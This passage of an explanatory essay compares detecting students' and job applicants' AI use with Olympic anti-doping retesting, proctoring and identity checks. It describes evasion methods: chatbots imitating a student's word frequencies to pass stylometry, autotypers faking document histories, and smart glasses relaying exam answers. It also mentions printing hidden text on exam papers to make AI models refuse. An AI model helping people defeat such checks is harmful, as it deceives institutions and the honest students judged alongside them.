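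Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had cheated. Topaz and Bahl say the marks don't justify any such number or show that any particular student cheated. The university told Serrano to report each case individually, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. He had announced in advance that he would cancel the midterm if the final results didn't roughly match it, and he did so, making the final worth 80% of the grade. This removed most of the benefit of cheating without his having to prove who had cheated, but honest students with good midterm marks lost them too.

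#### Is the pattern common?

*Argus* (2026) describes a system that scores homework for signs of AI use, and compares those scores with students' exam results. Students with the lowest AI-use scores averaged 73.6% in exams, while those with scores above 50 averaged 42.5%. AI use may have stopped some students from learning, but students who were already struggling may also have been more tempted to use it.

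Changes in how long students take can also point to AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems written in words, which a chatbot can easily answer, with problems that depend on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on the word problems fell by 11.6% relative to the graph problems in unsupervised work, but didn't change in supervised tests. That is good evidence of AI use in the group, but an individual student may work faster because of practice.

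The effect on university grades as a whole is less clear. The Decoder reports a study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university, in which the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses heavy on writing and programming. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 138,386 students and reports only small effects, which depended on the method of adjusting for the pandemic. Pre-university test scores still predicted grades about as well as before, even in courses where AI could help most, possibly because instructors had been moving away from assignments that a chatbot can do. Brown's near-zero correlation is therefore unlikely to be typical.

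### Comparing an essay with a student's own writing

A university could apply the same idea to writing style. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, relies on habits that writers rarely notice, such as how often they use common words. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used it on the disputed *Federalist* papers, essays written in the 1780s in support of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, and James Madison hardly used it at all. The disputed papers matched Madison's use of this and many other words.

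To check an essay, a university could measure how often the student uses many such words in supervised writing, calculate how far the essay departs from each of those rates, and average the differences. Turnitin released software in 2019 that compares students' essays with their earlier work, mainly to catch those who paid someone else to write for them.

Student essays are much shorter than the texts that made Mosteller and Wallace's method work. Even Hamilton would have had about a one in five chance of not using "upon" in a 500-word essay. Comparing the frequencies of many words helps, but a student also writes differently in an exam hall than at home with two weeks, a spelling checker and a friend's comments. These honest changes in conditions alter the measurements, as altitude alters blood readings, and permitted AI copy-editing would too.

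A more basic problem is that learning can keep raising a student's marks, while an athlete's natural haemoglobin has no comparable reason to keep rising. Suppose a student's marks on five tests are 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. If marks average 65 across the class, with a standard deviation of 12 between students and 5 within one student, the passport formulas give a 99% range of about 46 to 74 for the next test. The method would flag a mark of 75, even though it would continue the student's steady progress exactly. Allowing for a trend would fix this example, but some students improve suddenly when they finally understand a topic.

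The baseline may also be wrong from the start. A student who has used a chatbot for every essay since the first week has a consistent record, and the first piece to stand out would be one written without it in an exam. Sport has this problem with athletes who were already doping when officials opened their passports, although their blood values usually vary with their doses. A university can avoid the problem only by collecting supervised writing, and collecting more as students develop.

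A chatbot can imitate even a clean baseline, and imitation also helped some AI text get past ordinary detectors in Epoch AI's test. A student can give a chatbot several old essays and ask for a new one in the same style. Given the list of common words the university measures, the chatbot can rewrite the essay until the rate of each word falls within the student's normal range. An athlete has to take less of a drug to stay within range, and so gains less from it, but a student can stay within range even if the chatbot writes the whole essay.

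## Keeping work and testing it again years later

A student who has a chatbot imitate their style may get an essay past every check a university has today. But the university can keep the essay and check it again with whatever detectors exist in five or ten years. Anti-doping authorities have stored urine and blood samples for retesting since the 2004 Athens Olympics, and for two Games the retests caught far more dopers than the original tests did.

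### What the Olympic retests found

Officials took 4,800 samples at the 2008 Beijing Games and later retested 1,053 of them. The IOC (2017) names 65 athletes caught by the retests, 43 of them medallists. Five cases came in 2009, after laboratories gained a test for the blood-boosting drug CERA, and the other 60 came in 2016.

The International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* reports that retests of 2,727 samples led to 73 violations, and that the IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The IOC reallocated more medals than it withdrew because disqualifying one gold medallist can move three other athletes up a place.

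The figures for violations during the Games in this table are from the IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2019).

| Games | Samples taken | Violations found during the Games | Samples retested | Cases from retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 7 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | about 5,000 | 9 | 2,727 | 73 |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | 8 | not published | at least 11 positive results |

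The Rio figure is the newest. In January 2026 the International Testing Agency (2026) announced seven positive results, bringing the total to ten, and described the programme as nearly complete. In March it added a weightlifter who had finished fifth (International Testing Agency, 2026). Athletes can contest these results, so the number of confirmed violations may be lower.

#### Traces that last longer

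Most of the London cases, and most of those in weightlifting at both Games, involved anabolic steroids that laboratories had missed the first time. Some of a steroid's breakdown products appear in large amounts and disappear within days, while others, called long-term metabolites, appear in tiny amounts and persist for weeks. According to *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine*, the most useful marker is usually the one that lasts longest, even if little of it is present.

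Suppose the main product of a steroid starts at 1,000 units and halves every day, while a minor one starts at 10 units and halves every week. A laboratory that can detect 1 unit will find the main product for about 10 days and the minor one for about 23. An athlete who stops taking the drug three weeks before the Games will pass a test for the main product and fail a test for the minor one.

Dopers who stopped in time for the tests of 2008 or 2012 had adapted well to the checks they knew about. But their urine was kept frozen, and they couldn't prepare for later tests that detect compounds laboratories weren't looking for at the time.

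This also helps explain why Rio produced so few cases. According to the International Testing Agency (2023), the Rio laboratory already had the long-term metabolite method in 2016, so the retests had less to add. Athletes may also have doped less, or switched to other drugs. Wassong (2026) notes in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* that officials haven't published how many Rio samples they retested, so nobody outside can calculate the rate.

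Longer detection windows also pick up more traces of accidental contamination. Sinner could trace his positive tests to massages from the same month, but an athlete who learns of a positive result eight years later is unlikely to be able to work out what they ate or touched.

#### Weightlifting, and why the yields don't measure doping

The Beijing and London retests caught 61 weightlifters, including 34 medallists, according to *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021). Two steroids, stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, appeared in 58 of the 61 cases. In the men's under-94-kilogram event in London, all three medallists and five other lifters tested positive. The gold went to the man who had finished fifth and the bronze to the man who had finished ninth. Officials sent the new bronze medallist home from the Rio Games after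 he tested positive too.

About 515 weightlifters competed at the two Games, so the retests caught roughly 12% of them. That is a reasonable minimum for the rate of doping in the sport, since some users will have stopped early enough to pass even the new test.

The rates for whole Games are harder to interpret, because officials choose which samples to retest. They favour risky sports and countries, act on intelligence, and check that a sample is still in good enough condition. By November 2017 the IOC had found 44 cases among the 584 London samples it had chosen, or 7.5%. Across all 2,727 samples eventually retested, the rate fell to 2.7%, probably because the later batches included more athletes whom officials had less reason to suspect. Neither percentage applies to the samples that officials left in storage.

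### The price of waiting

Retesting gives some athletes the medals they should have won, and its penalties can extend beyond the athlete who doped. In 2017 the international weightlifting federation suspended nine national federations for a year because retests had found three or more doping cases in each. Innocent teammates can also lose medals. Usain Bolt had to return a relay gold from Beijing after a retest caught Nesta Carter, who had run on the same team.

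But correcting results eight years later leaves a lot of damage in place. At least eight athletes appear on the IOC's lists for both Beijing and London, including the Kazakh weightlifter Ilya Ilin, who won gold at both. A better test in 2008 might have kept them out of London. In the Rio retests, one positive result belongs to the sprinter who placed eighth in the women's 200 metres, according to AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests*. If the result stands, another runner missed the chance to run in an Olympic final and can't get it back.

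A positive retest may also come too late to punish the offender. The Russian wrestler Besik Kudukhov, who won silver in London, had died by the time a retest of his sample came back positive, so the IOC closed the case and his result stood. Retired athletes lose their medals, but a ban from competition has little effect on them.

Even a small case can take more than ten years. Officials took a urine sample from the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov on 12 August 2016, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport disqualified his 15th-place result on 18 September 2026, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

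#### When to open the bottle

Sports bodies could retest samples earlier, but each analysis uses up some of the urine, so the IOC prefers to wait for better tests unless it has a particular reason to hurry. Waiting gives the tests time to improve, but it also makes the result matter less to anyone still competing.

Before the 2024 Paris Games, the International Testing Agency retested Rio samples from athletes who were still active, and it left the others until 2025. It announced its first two cases shortly before Paris, and neither athlete was due to compete there (International Testing Agency, 2024).

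WADA extended the time limit from eight to ten years for samples collected from 2015 onwards. Officials must notify the athlete within that period, but the hearing can come later, as Daurov's did. They have also begun to store samples from the months before a Games, when dopers are more likely to be using drugs. The IOC supports a central storage facility for these samples with a fund of up to $5 million (International Testing Agency, 2022).

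#### Does the threat deter anyone?

Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues (2018), in *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, asked 146 leading German cyclists and track and field athletes to rate anti-doping measures from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective). More retesting scored 3.7, well below better laboratory methods at 4.3 and just above more frequent testing at 3.6. They also cite an earlier study in which athletes rated the risk of a later positive test as only half as strong a deterrent as getting caught soon after giving the sample.

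These are opinions about deterrence, and most of the athletes answered before the large wave of cases in 2016. The London cases are more direct evidence, and they are discouraging. In 2009 the IOC had announced cases from retested Beijing samples, so athletes in London could have known the risk. At least 73 of them doped anyway, though nobody can count those who decided not to.

### Scoring old essays again

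Text is far easier to store than urine samples. A 2,000-word essay takes up about 12 kilobytes, so 40 essays from each of 10,000 students would fit on a cheap memory stick. Software can score the essays repeatedly without using them up.

Rescoring would probably catch many careless users. Detectors were weak in early 2023, but the best current ones catch nearly all text of the kind students pasted straight from ChatGPT then. Rescoring could also catch some people who took precautions. Pangram did much better than GPTZero on the disguised passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, so a university that had relied on GPTZero could run Pangram on its archive and find essays that GPTZero had missed.

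The comparison with steroids doesn't hold for more careful users of AI. Dopers can't control which breakdown products appear in their urine, so they can't remove one that chemists haven't discovered. But if a student rewrites a chatbot's argument entirely in their own words, no future instrument can recover the original conversation from the file. A later detector might flag the argument itself as typical of a chatbot, but people borrow common arguments too.

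Newer detectors also won't be better at everything. A detector trained mostly on the output of 2032 chatbots may be worse at recognising text from GPT-4. It could also wrongly flag more honest work from 2026, because the way people write will have changed and the detector will have learned from newer prose. The university can guard against this only if it prepares now. It could set aside several hundred essays that students write under supervision in 2026, and run any future detector on those before using it on the rest.

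#### Every new score is another chance of a false flag

With a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest essays, a student who hands in 40 has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag. If the university rescores all 40 every year for ten years, each time with a new detector whose errors are independent, there are 400 chances for a mistake:

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%

Successive detectors' errors won't be fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. But even a much smaller increase would be unfair to a graduate who no longer has the notes or drafts that might have answered the charge. A university that wants to rescore old work should decide in advance how many times it will do so, and set a stricter threshold for each round.

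A school that keeps essays for later testing should also keep the assignment instructions. The retests of samples from the 2012 London Olympics looked for substances that WADA had banned that year, and a later panel can apply that list because WADA published it. A panel reviewing an essay in 2032 can't tell whether the teacher allowed chatbots for copy-editing unless somebody saved the instructions.

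### Keeping more than the finished text

#### Drafts and watermark keys

Urine is worth retesting years later because it contains much more than the first laboratory looked for. The closest equivalent for an essay is the document's version history, which may record when each sentence appeared, which passages were added all at once and how the argument changed. Analysts could later find signs in it that nobody checks for now. But a version history is easier to fake than a urine sample that an official watched the athlete produce, since software can type out a chatbot's essay slowly, with pauses and corrections.

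Watermarks could make it even more useful to store student work. If companies provide better tools for checking watermarks in 2029, a university could test the essays it received in 2026, so a student who hands in watermarked text today risks being caught later. Changes in how people write might make a detector less reliable, but they wouldn't have that effect on a watermark test.

A dated archive also limits forgery. Someone who steals a key in 2029 can write new text that appears to come from Claude, but can't put it into a file the university has held since 2026. Retesting works only if the company has kept its old keys and the student didn't reword the essay with an unmarked model.

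#### Matching essays against providers' records

Providers could also store the answers their models give. A provider would convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same with a suspicious essay, and search for the stored answer whose numbers are closest. Rewording changes an essay's words much more than its meaning, so the match can survive edits that would remove a watermark.

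Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 on a collection of 15 million AI-written texts. After another model had paraphrased the texts, the search still found 80% to 97% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human writing. That error rate is too high for accusing people, and it would be harder to keep low in a real archive, where a thousand students may have asked about the causes of the First World War and an honest essay will resemble some of the answers.

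Still, an examiner can check a match by comparing the stored answer with the essay, as in a plagiarism case, while a detector score provides no source text to compare. An answer dated after the deadline can't be the source. The examiner would also need the student's side of the conversation, because a student who pasted in their own finished essay and asked for comments may have got most of it back in the reply, and the reply alone would look like the source of the essay.

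#### Privacy

A full record of every chatbot conversation would include much besides homework, since people also ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds, and the obligation ended that September. Universities that required a full record would be asking for more than the court did, with a weaker claim to it.

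Storing only the lists of numbers would protect the text less than it seems to. In another 2023 study, John Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short passages word for word from such lists. A company could instead store scrambled fingerprints of exact phrases, which are harder to reverse, but a student could avoid a match by rewording. No provider has a record of text that a student generates with a model run at home.

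Keeping essays also raises privacy questions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2017 Nowak case that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. EU law doesn't let organisations keep personal data longer than they need it, so a university there would have to justify a fixed retention period and then delete the files. Version histories need a shorter period than essays because they also show when a student worked and what the student deleted.

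### What a late finding should lead to

Universities already punish old offences. In 2013 the University of Düsseldorf revoked the doctorate of Annette Schavan, then Germany's education minister, because of plagiarism in her 1980 thesis. She denied any intent to deceive and resigned as minister within days. Even after 33 years, anyone could compare her thesis with its sources. A graduate accused because of a new detector's score would have no such evidence to examine, and the university would have only the score to present in court.

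An essay's score on a later test should therefore never be enough on its own to revoke a degree. A watermark or a matching record from an AI provider might be enough, if the assignment's rules clearly forbade using AI. Even then, the IOC's practice is a good guide to a proportionate penalty. It cancels an athlete's results from the Games at which they doped and leaves any longer ban to the sport's federation. A university could similarly cancel the credit for the one essay and check whether the graduate still qualifies for the degree.

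Journals have a different duty, because other researchers rely on a paper for as long as it stands. If a paper turns out to contain invented data or references, the journal should correct or retract it, however old it is and whether a person or an AI wrote it. Undeclared AI polishing of a sound paper harms readers much less, and after a few years a note added to the paper would be enough.

A finding of hidden AI use quickly becomes less useful to an employer as time passes. Someone who secretly used a chatbot to pass a programming interview may have written good code for the five years since, which is far better evidence of ability than the interview was. The finding is still relevant to the person's honesty, but dismissal would be hard to justify unless they had lied about something that still mattered to the job.

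Keeping samples for ten years suits sport because new tests take a long time to develop and medals keep their value. But the best time to rescore students' work is shortly before they graduate, when the university can still ask for drafts, set a supervised piece of work and withhold the degree. For most essays, detectors would have had two or three years to improve by then. Students who knew about the rescoring from the start would expect a check that didn't yet exist when they handed in their work, and innocent students could still answer an accusation.

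## Supervising exams and interviews, and questioning authors

Rescoring an old essay can't help when the student has reworded it thoroughly. Universities and employers can get better evidence by watching people work, a method sport has long relied on, or by questioning them afterwards.

### Why officials watch athletes give samples

The Belgian cyclist Michel Pollentier took the lead in the 1978 Tour de France on the climb to Alpe d'Huez. At the doping control afterwards, officials found that he had hidden a rubber bulb of someone else's urine under his clothes, with a tube to release it, and the organisers expelled him. If officials had missed the bulb, the laboratory would have correctly reported the sample as clean.

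Athletes have also spoiled their own samples. In 1998 testers visited the home of Michelle Smith, an Irish swimmer with three Olympic gold medals, and the urine she gave them contained enough alcohol to kill a person. Swimming's world governing body banned her for four years for tampering, which she denied.

WADA's current rules make both tricks harder. Athletes must bare their bodies from mid-torso to knees so that the official can see there is no device. The official also measures the urine's density, because drinking a lot of water can dilute traces of a drug. A 90-millilitre sample must be at least 0.5% denser than water, and an athlete whose sample is too dilute has to give another. The sample is then sealed in bottles to prevent tampering, which protects athletes against sabotage and officials against fraud. Sealing works only if the people guarding the bottles are honest. At the 2014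 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials secretly opened sealed bottles and replaced the urine.

Watching an athlete give a urine sample proves whose it is, but a laboratory still has to test it for drugs. Supervising an exam achieves more, because the candidate does all the marked work under observation, so nobody has to look for traces of AI in the answers.

Exams have another advantage. A runner who built muscle on steroids in winter still has some of it in August, but a student who had a chatbot do the homework brings only what they learned into the exam hall. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that college students' study time on maths word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems in the three years or so after ChatGPT's release. In supervised placement tests, their odds of getting these problems right fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval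 2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85%. Supervision therefore removed the benefit of using AI and revealed that students had learned less.

### The return to the exam hall

Princeton University had let students sit exams without supervisors since 1893, relying on their promise not to cheat. In 2026 it brought supervisors back (The Daily Princetonian, *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report*, 2026). Lecturers had already begun to abandon unsupervised exams. Topaz and Bahl note that scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later.

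Professional bodies have moved the same way. ACCA, a global accountancy body, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. Since March 2026 it has offered them only in countries where it has no exam centre, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that its chief executive, Helen Brand, said the safeguards could no longer keep up with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI.

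The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, returned to test centres in August 2026. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to organised cheating services in mainland China, so AI was only part of the background. The company blog GradPilot's *Remote LSAT Is Ending* quotes the test's owner as saying remote tests accounted for most "score holds", or integrity reviews, although only a minority of candidates tested remotely. A review isn't proof of cheating, and officials may have looked harder at remote tests.

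Students also cheat in supervised exams. In summer 2025, schools and exam boards in England recorded 5,025 cases of student malpractice against 17.5 million entries, or about one case for every 3,500 entries, according to Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level*. Of these cases, 2,225 involved phones and other smart devices, and 545 of those led to disqualification, according to Ofqual's *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026). Like the percentage of positive doping tests, these figures count only the people who got caught. They may also include students who forgot that a phone was in their pocket.

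### Remote supervision

Remote proctoring tries to supervise candidates outside an exam hall. Software on each candidate's computer records the screen, webcam and microphone, and either a person watches live or a program flags suspicious moments for someone to review.

Supervision does seem to change behaviour. Topaz and Bahl describe a study of 648 students in two online courses, published before ChatGPT existed. When a webcam recorded the exam, average scores were 18.6 percentage points lower in economics and 13.5 lower in geography than in earlier terms without one. Some of the difference may come from the stress of being on camera, or from differences between the classes. A review of 49 studies of ability tests found a much smaller gap, with unsupervised candidates ahead by 0.20 standard deviations, or 3 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks. The gap was larger for questions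 whose answers were easy to look up online, and chatbots have since made nearly every answer easy to look up.

Proctoring can deter cheats without catching them. In 2021 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested the proctoring program Proctorio on 30 computer science students, asking six to cheat and five others to act nervously. The program flagged none of the six cheats, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. The sample was small, and a system that catches 39% of cheats would still miss all six about 5% of the time. But the students knew about the system and were trying to defeat it, which is the situation that matters. The researchers compared proctoring to a placebo, because it deterred people who believed it worked.

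Instructors also had mixed opinions. In *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), 11 of 26 instructors who used online proctoring tools agreed at least somewhat that the tools made cheating less likely. One nursing instructor thought the software caught less than a quarter of cheating, and pointed out that students could find workarounds online.

Supervision places a considerable burden on honest students. Some systems have candidates film their room before the exam, and in 2022 a US federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by scanning his bedroom before a chemistry test. A study that year found that one automated system flagged students with darker skin more often.

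#### Reading the computer's log

A university can also use the exam software's record of what each candidate did. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) describes a 25-question multiple-choice exam in a computer laboratory, with an instructor in the room and 90 seconds for each question. The software counted how often students selected text, right-clicked or left the exam page, which are all steps in copying a question into a chatbot.

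Akçapınar (2026), in *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics*, used such logs to label 23 of 52 students (44%) as high-risk in a supervised exam. If most of them cheated, having an instructor in the room did little to stop students who had computers in front of them. But nobody established how many did, and some people select text to keep their place as they read. Akçapınar also tried to predict who would get the label from their online activity in the first eight weeks of the course. The best model was right for 73% of students, compared with 56% for calling everyone low-risk. That accuracy is far too low to justify treating anyone differently, particularly when the label itself may be wrong.

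Paper exams and locked university computers avoid the problem, because a candidate would have to bring in their own device to use AI.

### Smart glasses

In 2026, a University of Auckland student wore smart glasses during a test after staff had announced that smart glasses and watches were not allowed. An invigilator (exam supervisor) noticed the glasses, took them away and let the student finish, according to 1News' *Uni student caught wearing smart glasses in exam* (2026). The university investigated and imposed a penalty that it would not disclose.

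These glasses look like ordinary spectacles but contain a small camera, and many can display text that only the wearer can see. The camera photographs a question, an AI model answers it, and the answer appears in the lens. Samaa TV's *China students rent AI smart glasses for exam assistance* reports that in a trial at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), a candidate using AI glasses averaged 92.5 against a class average of 72, and ranked in the top five of 100 students. The glasses reportedly used a model similar to ChatGPT 5.2, which is now about a year old.

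Universities mostly detect smart glasses by looking at them. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at Auckland, said they tend to have broad hinges or a large bridge. If a student needs the glasses to see, invigilators will put tape over the camera instead of taking them away. The tape stops the camera from capturing the questions, but the glasses can still display notes the student stored beforehand. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports that South China Agricultural University disciplined several students in 2026 for bringing smart glasses and other devices into exams, and that students there said black-framed glasses now got closer checks.

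In summer 2026 HKUST compared two consumer models of smart glasses, then tested six ways of detecting the more threatening one. It concluded that the most reliable defence for now is for invigilators to enforce the ban strictly, patrol for odd behaviour and inspect frames by hand. If 180 of 300 candidates wear glasses and each inspection takes 20 seconds, ten invigilators can finish in six minutes.

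England's exams regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, is more worried, and warned in The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) that nobody should underestimate the challenge. An assessment expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) went further and called wearable AI a death blow to exams as we know them. That is premature while invigilators can still spot the frames. But the Auckland case offers little reassurance, because a student whose glasses looked ordinary would never have made the news. Cheating also gets harder to spot each time manufacturers make the frames slimmer.

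#### Changing the exam paper

Two proposals aim to make a photograph of the exam paper useless. One, *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026), borrows from 3D cinema, where polarising filters in the viewer's glasses separate two overlapping images on the screen. The exam board would print the paper so that it looked blurred without such filters, and would lend every candidate filter glasses, with prescription inserts where needed. Any other eyewear would then stand out. But a cheat might still hide a camera behind a matching filter, and the board would have to supply and fit glasses for every candidate.

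*SEOYUN* (2026) proposes printing text beside each question that would lead an AI model to refuse to answer. This has the same weakness as ICML's hidden instructions, because AI companies are training their models to ignore such text. The method has not yet been tested with real smart glasses, or with people to see whether they can still read the exam paper. For now, South Korea's 2027 college entrance exam lists smart glasses among the banned devices.

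### What supervision costs and what it can't test

With one invigilator for every 30 candidates, a three-hour exam for 300 students takes 30 hours of staff time. Candidates also have to travel. When ACCA withdrew its home exams, PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quoted a student who called the decision "ridiculous" unless the body opened more centres. According to Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, people can take the LSAT at home if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre. Someone who lives 170 miles away and can drive there in under three hours doesn't qualify on distance and faces a 340-mile round trip. People whose medical needs a centre can't meet can also test at home, but they must accept live human supervision and tighter security.

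More seriously, a supervised exam measures only what a person can do alone in a few hours. It can't show whether a history student can find the right documents over two months, or whether a programmer can keep a large project working as it grows. It also takes away the time to revise, when many people do their best writing. An athlete can give a urine sample and go back to training, but a university that supervised all assessed work would have to give up most long projects.

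A compromise is to keep the project but give credit for it only to students who pass a supervised exam on the same material. Students who had a chatbot do the project could still earn its marks, but they would have to show that they had learned the subject.

### Hiring

Employers face much the same choice, but they mostly want to predict who will do the job well, so AI help in an application matters to them mainly if it makes that prediction worse.

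#### Do written applications still tell employers anything?

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert examined this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using data from Freelancer.com, a site where programmers bid for short jobs with written proposals. Before chatbots, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and employers valued tailored proposals. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the writer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Once AI could tailor proposals for everyone, employers stopped paying extra for them. In Galdin and Silbert's model of a market where written proposals carry no information, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

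*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, studied a cover-letter tool offered by a freelance site. Access to the tool made people's letters fit the jobs better and won them more replies. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51%, and employers relied more on workers' past jobs. The study covered short online contracts, and an employer filling a permanent post has more ways to judge people.

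Help with the wording alone may do no harm. In an earlier experiment on an online labour market with about half a million jobseekers, Emma van Inwegen and colleagues gave some of them software that corrected the writing in their CVs. Those jobseekers were 8% more likely to be hired, and their employers were no less satisfied. Clearer writing apparently helped employers see skills that applicants really had. By contrast, a tool that invents a tailored argument for each job hides how much interest and understanding the applicant has.

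#### AI help during a video interview

Roy Lee used a hidden AI program to get through an interview at Amazon, although interviews were supposed to be harder to fake than written applications.

The best test of whether interviewers notice comes from interviewing.io, a company that sells practice interviews. In 2024 it asked candidates to cheat with ChatGPT in practice coding interviews and didn't tell the interviewers. When interviewers used well-known questions, 73% of the candidates who cheated passed, compared with about 53% of candidates on the platform generally. With newly written questions, 25% passed. No interviewer reported suspecting cheating. The company benefits if people think ordinary interviews don't work, and the experiment included only a few dozen interviews. The result for new questions is also out of date, since today's models solve unfamiliar programming problems far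 better than the ChatGPT of early 2024.

Nobody knows how common cheating in interviews is. Firms that sell interview-monitoring software publish high percentages, but they choose what counts as a sign of cheating and profit from a high number. Gartner, which sells advice to employers rather than monitoring software, surveyed 3,000 job candidates in 2025, and 6% admitted to posing as someone else in an interview or having someone else pose as them. The true share of cheaters is probably higher, because some people won't admit it and the question didn't cover reading a chatbot's answers from a second screen.

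#### Impostors

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, reported that it had hired a North Korean. The man used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and passed four video interviews. The company found out when the laptop it sent him began loading malicious software. KnowBe4 had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story, and court records show that the problem is widespread. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops running in her Arizona home so that the workers appeared to be in the country.

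These workers often did the job they were hired for, so a skills test wouldn't have exposed them. Employers need to know who is at the keyboard, which is similar to checking an athlete's passport at doping control. Meeting a candidate in person once and checking their documents defeats face-swapping software, but it doesn't stop someone from passing the interview and then handing the work to another person. Employers of remote staff therefore have to check identity again after hiring.

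#### Back to the office, or AI for everyone

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round to make sure that candidates had "the fundamentals". Google can still hold the early rounds by video and pay travel costs only for people it may hire.

Other companies changed the test rather than the setting. The design-software company Canva announced in 2025 that it expected engineering candidates to use AI tools in interviews. It had found that AI could easily solve its old questions, so it wrote longer and vaguer ones that require candidates to decide what to build and to check the AI's code. That year, Meta also began trying interviews in which candidates could use an AI assistant, and told staff that the format was closer to real work and made cheating with AI less effective.

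Allowing AI removes the need to detect it, but the test must still separate good candidates from bad ones, which gets harder as models improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave engineering applicants a take-home test in which they had to make a program run faster and could use AI. Tristan Hume, one of its engineers, wrote in January 2026 that more than 1,000 people had taken the test, but that Claude Opus 4 then beat most human applicants within the time limit and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them. A candidate could score well by handing the task to Claude, so the score was no longer a good measure of the candidate's ability. Hume replaced the test with puzzles so unlike ordinary programming that the model did badly on them, though this made the test less realistic. Models have improved a great deal since, so the new test probably won't stay useful for long either.

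In-person interviews without AI go out of date more slowly, but they measure how well candidates work without a tool they will use every day. An employer that can run both kinds of interview learns the most by doing so. Employers can also watch a new employee's work during the first few months, a check that universities lack.

### Version histories and keystroke logs

When nobody can watch the work, the next best evidence is a record of it, such as the version history that Google Docs and Microsoft Word can keep. Some writing tools also log every keystroke.

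Typing patterns can also show whether someone is composing or copying. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Scott Crossley and colleagues compared people writing their own essays with people copying out existing ones. Those composing paused more before words and sentences, and revised more. A program trained on these differences told the two groups apart with 99% accuracy. This would catch a student who avoids pasting by retyping a chatbot's essay from a second screen. But the people copying essays had no reason to disguise it, so 99% is a best case.

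Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, describes "autotypers", which type a finished essay into a document over several hours, adding typing errors, deletions and edits so that the history looks like a real writing session. Videos on TikTok and YouTube advertise them to students. Some companies offer tools for both detection and evasion. Grammarly gives teachers a tool that checks a document's history for signs of AI, and the same app can generate text and rewrite it to sound human. Jenny Maxwell, who runs education at Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end".

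An autotyper adds only superficial false starts. Real drafts usually contain abandoned ideas and a section that moved because the argument changed. But a chatbot can also write a series of plausible drafts, so this difference may not last.

Records still catch careless cheats, as in the Massachusetts school case. They also help honest students respond when a detector flags their work, though universities should trust the records less than they did before autotypers. A missing history proves little unless the rules required one from the start, and the NeurIPS policy did not require one. A teacher who wants version histories should say so when setting the work and name a program that everyone can use.

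### Questioning authors about their work

An examiner can ask a student about choices the essay doesn't explain, such as why they chose one source over another, or ask what would happen to the argument if a particular fact were false. A student who copied the essay without reading it will struggle within a minute or two.

Interview questions test understanding, not authorship. Someone who studied a chatbot's essay for an evening may do well, and a student who wrote every word may go blank. Suppose 60 of 300 students had a chatbot write their essays, and 70% of those fail a short interview along with 5% of the honest students. Then 42 cheats and 12 honest students fail, so more than a fifth of those who fail are honest. A failed interview is therefore a good reason to look at the drafts or set a second piece of work, but not to impose an immediate penalty. These percentages are invented because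 reliable ones don't exist, but a university could measure them by asking volunteers to hand in a chatbot's essay, giving them an evening to prepare, and mixing them in with honest students at interview.

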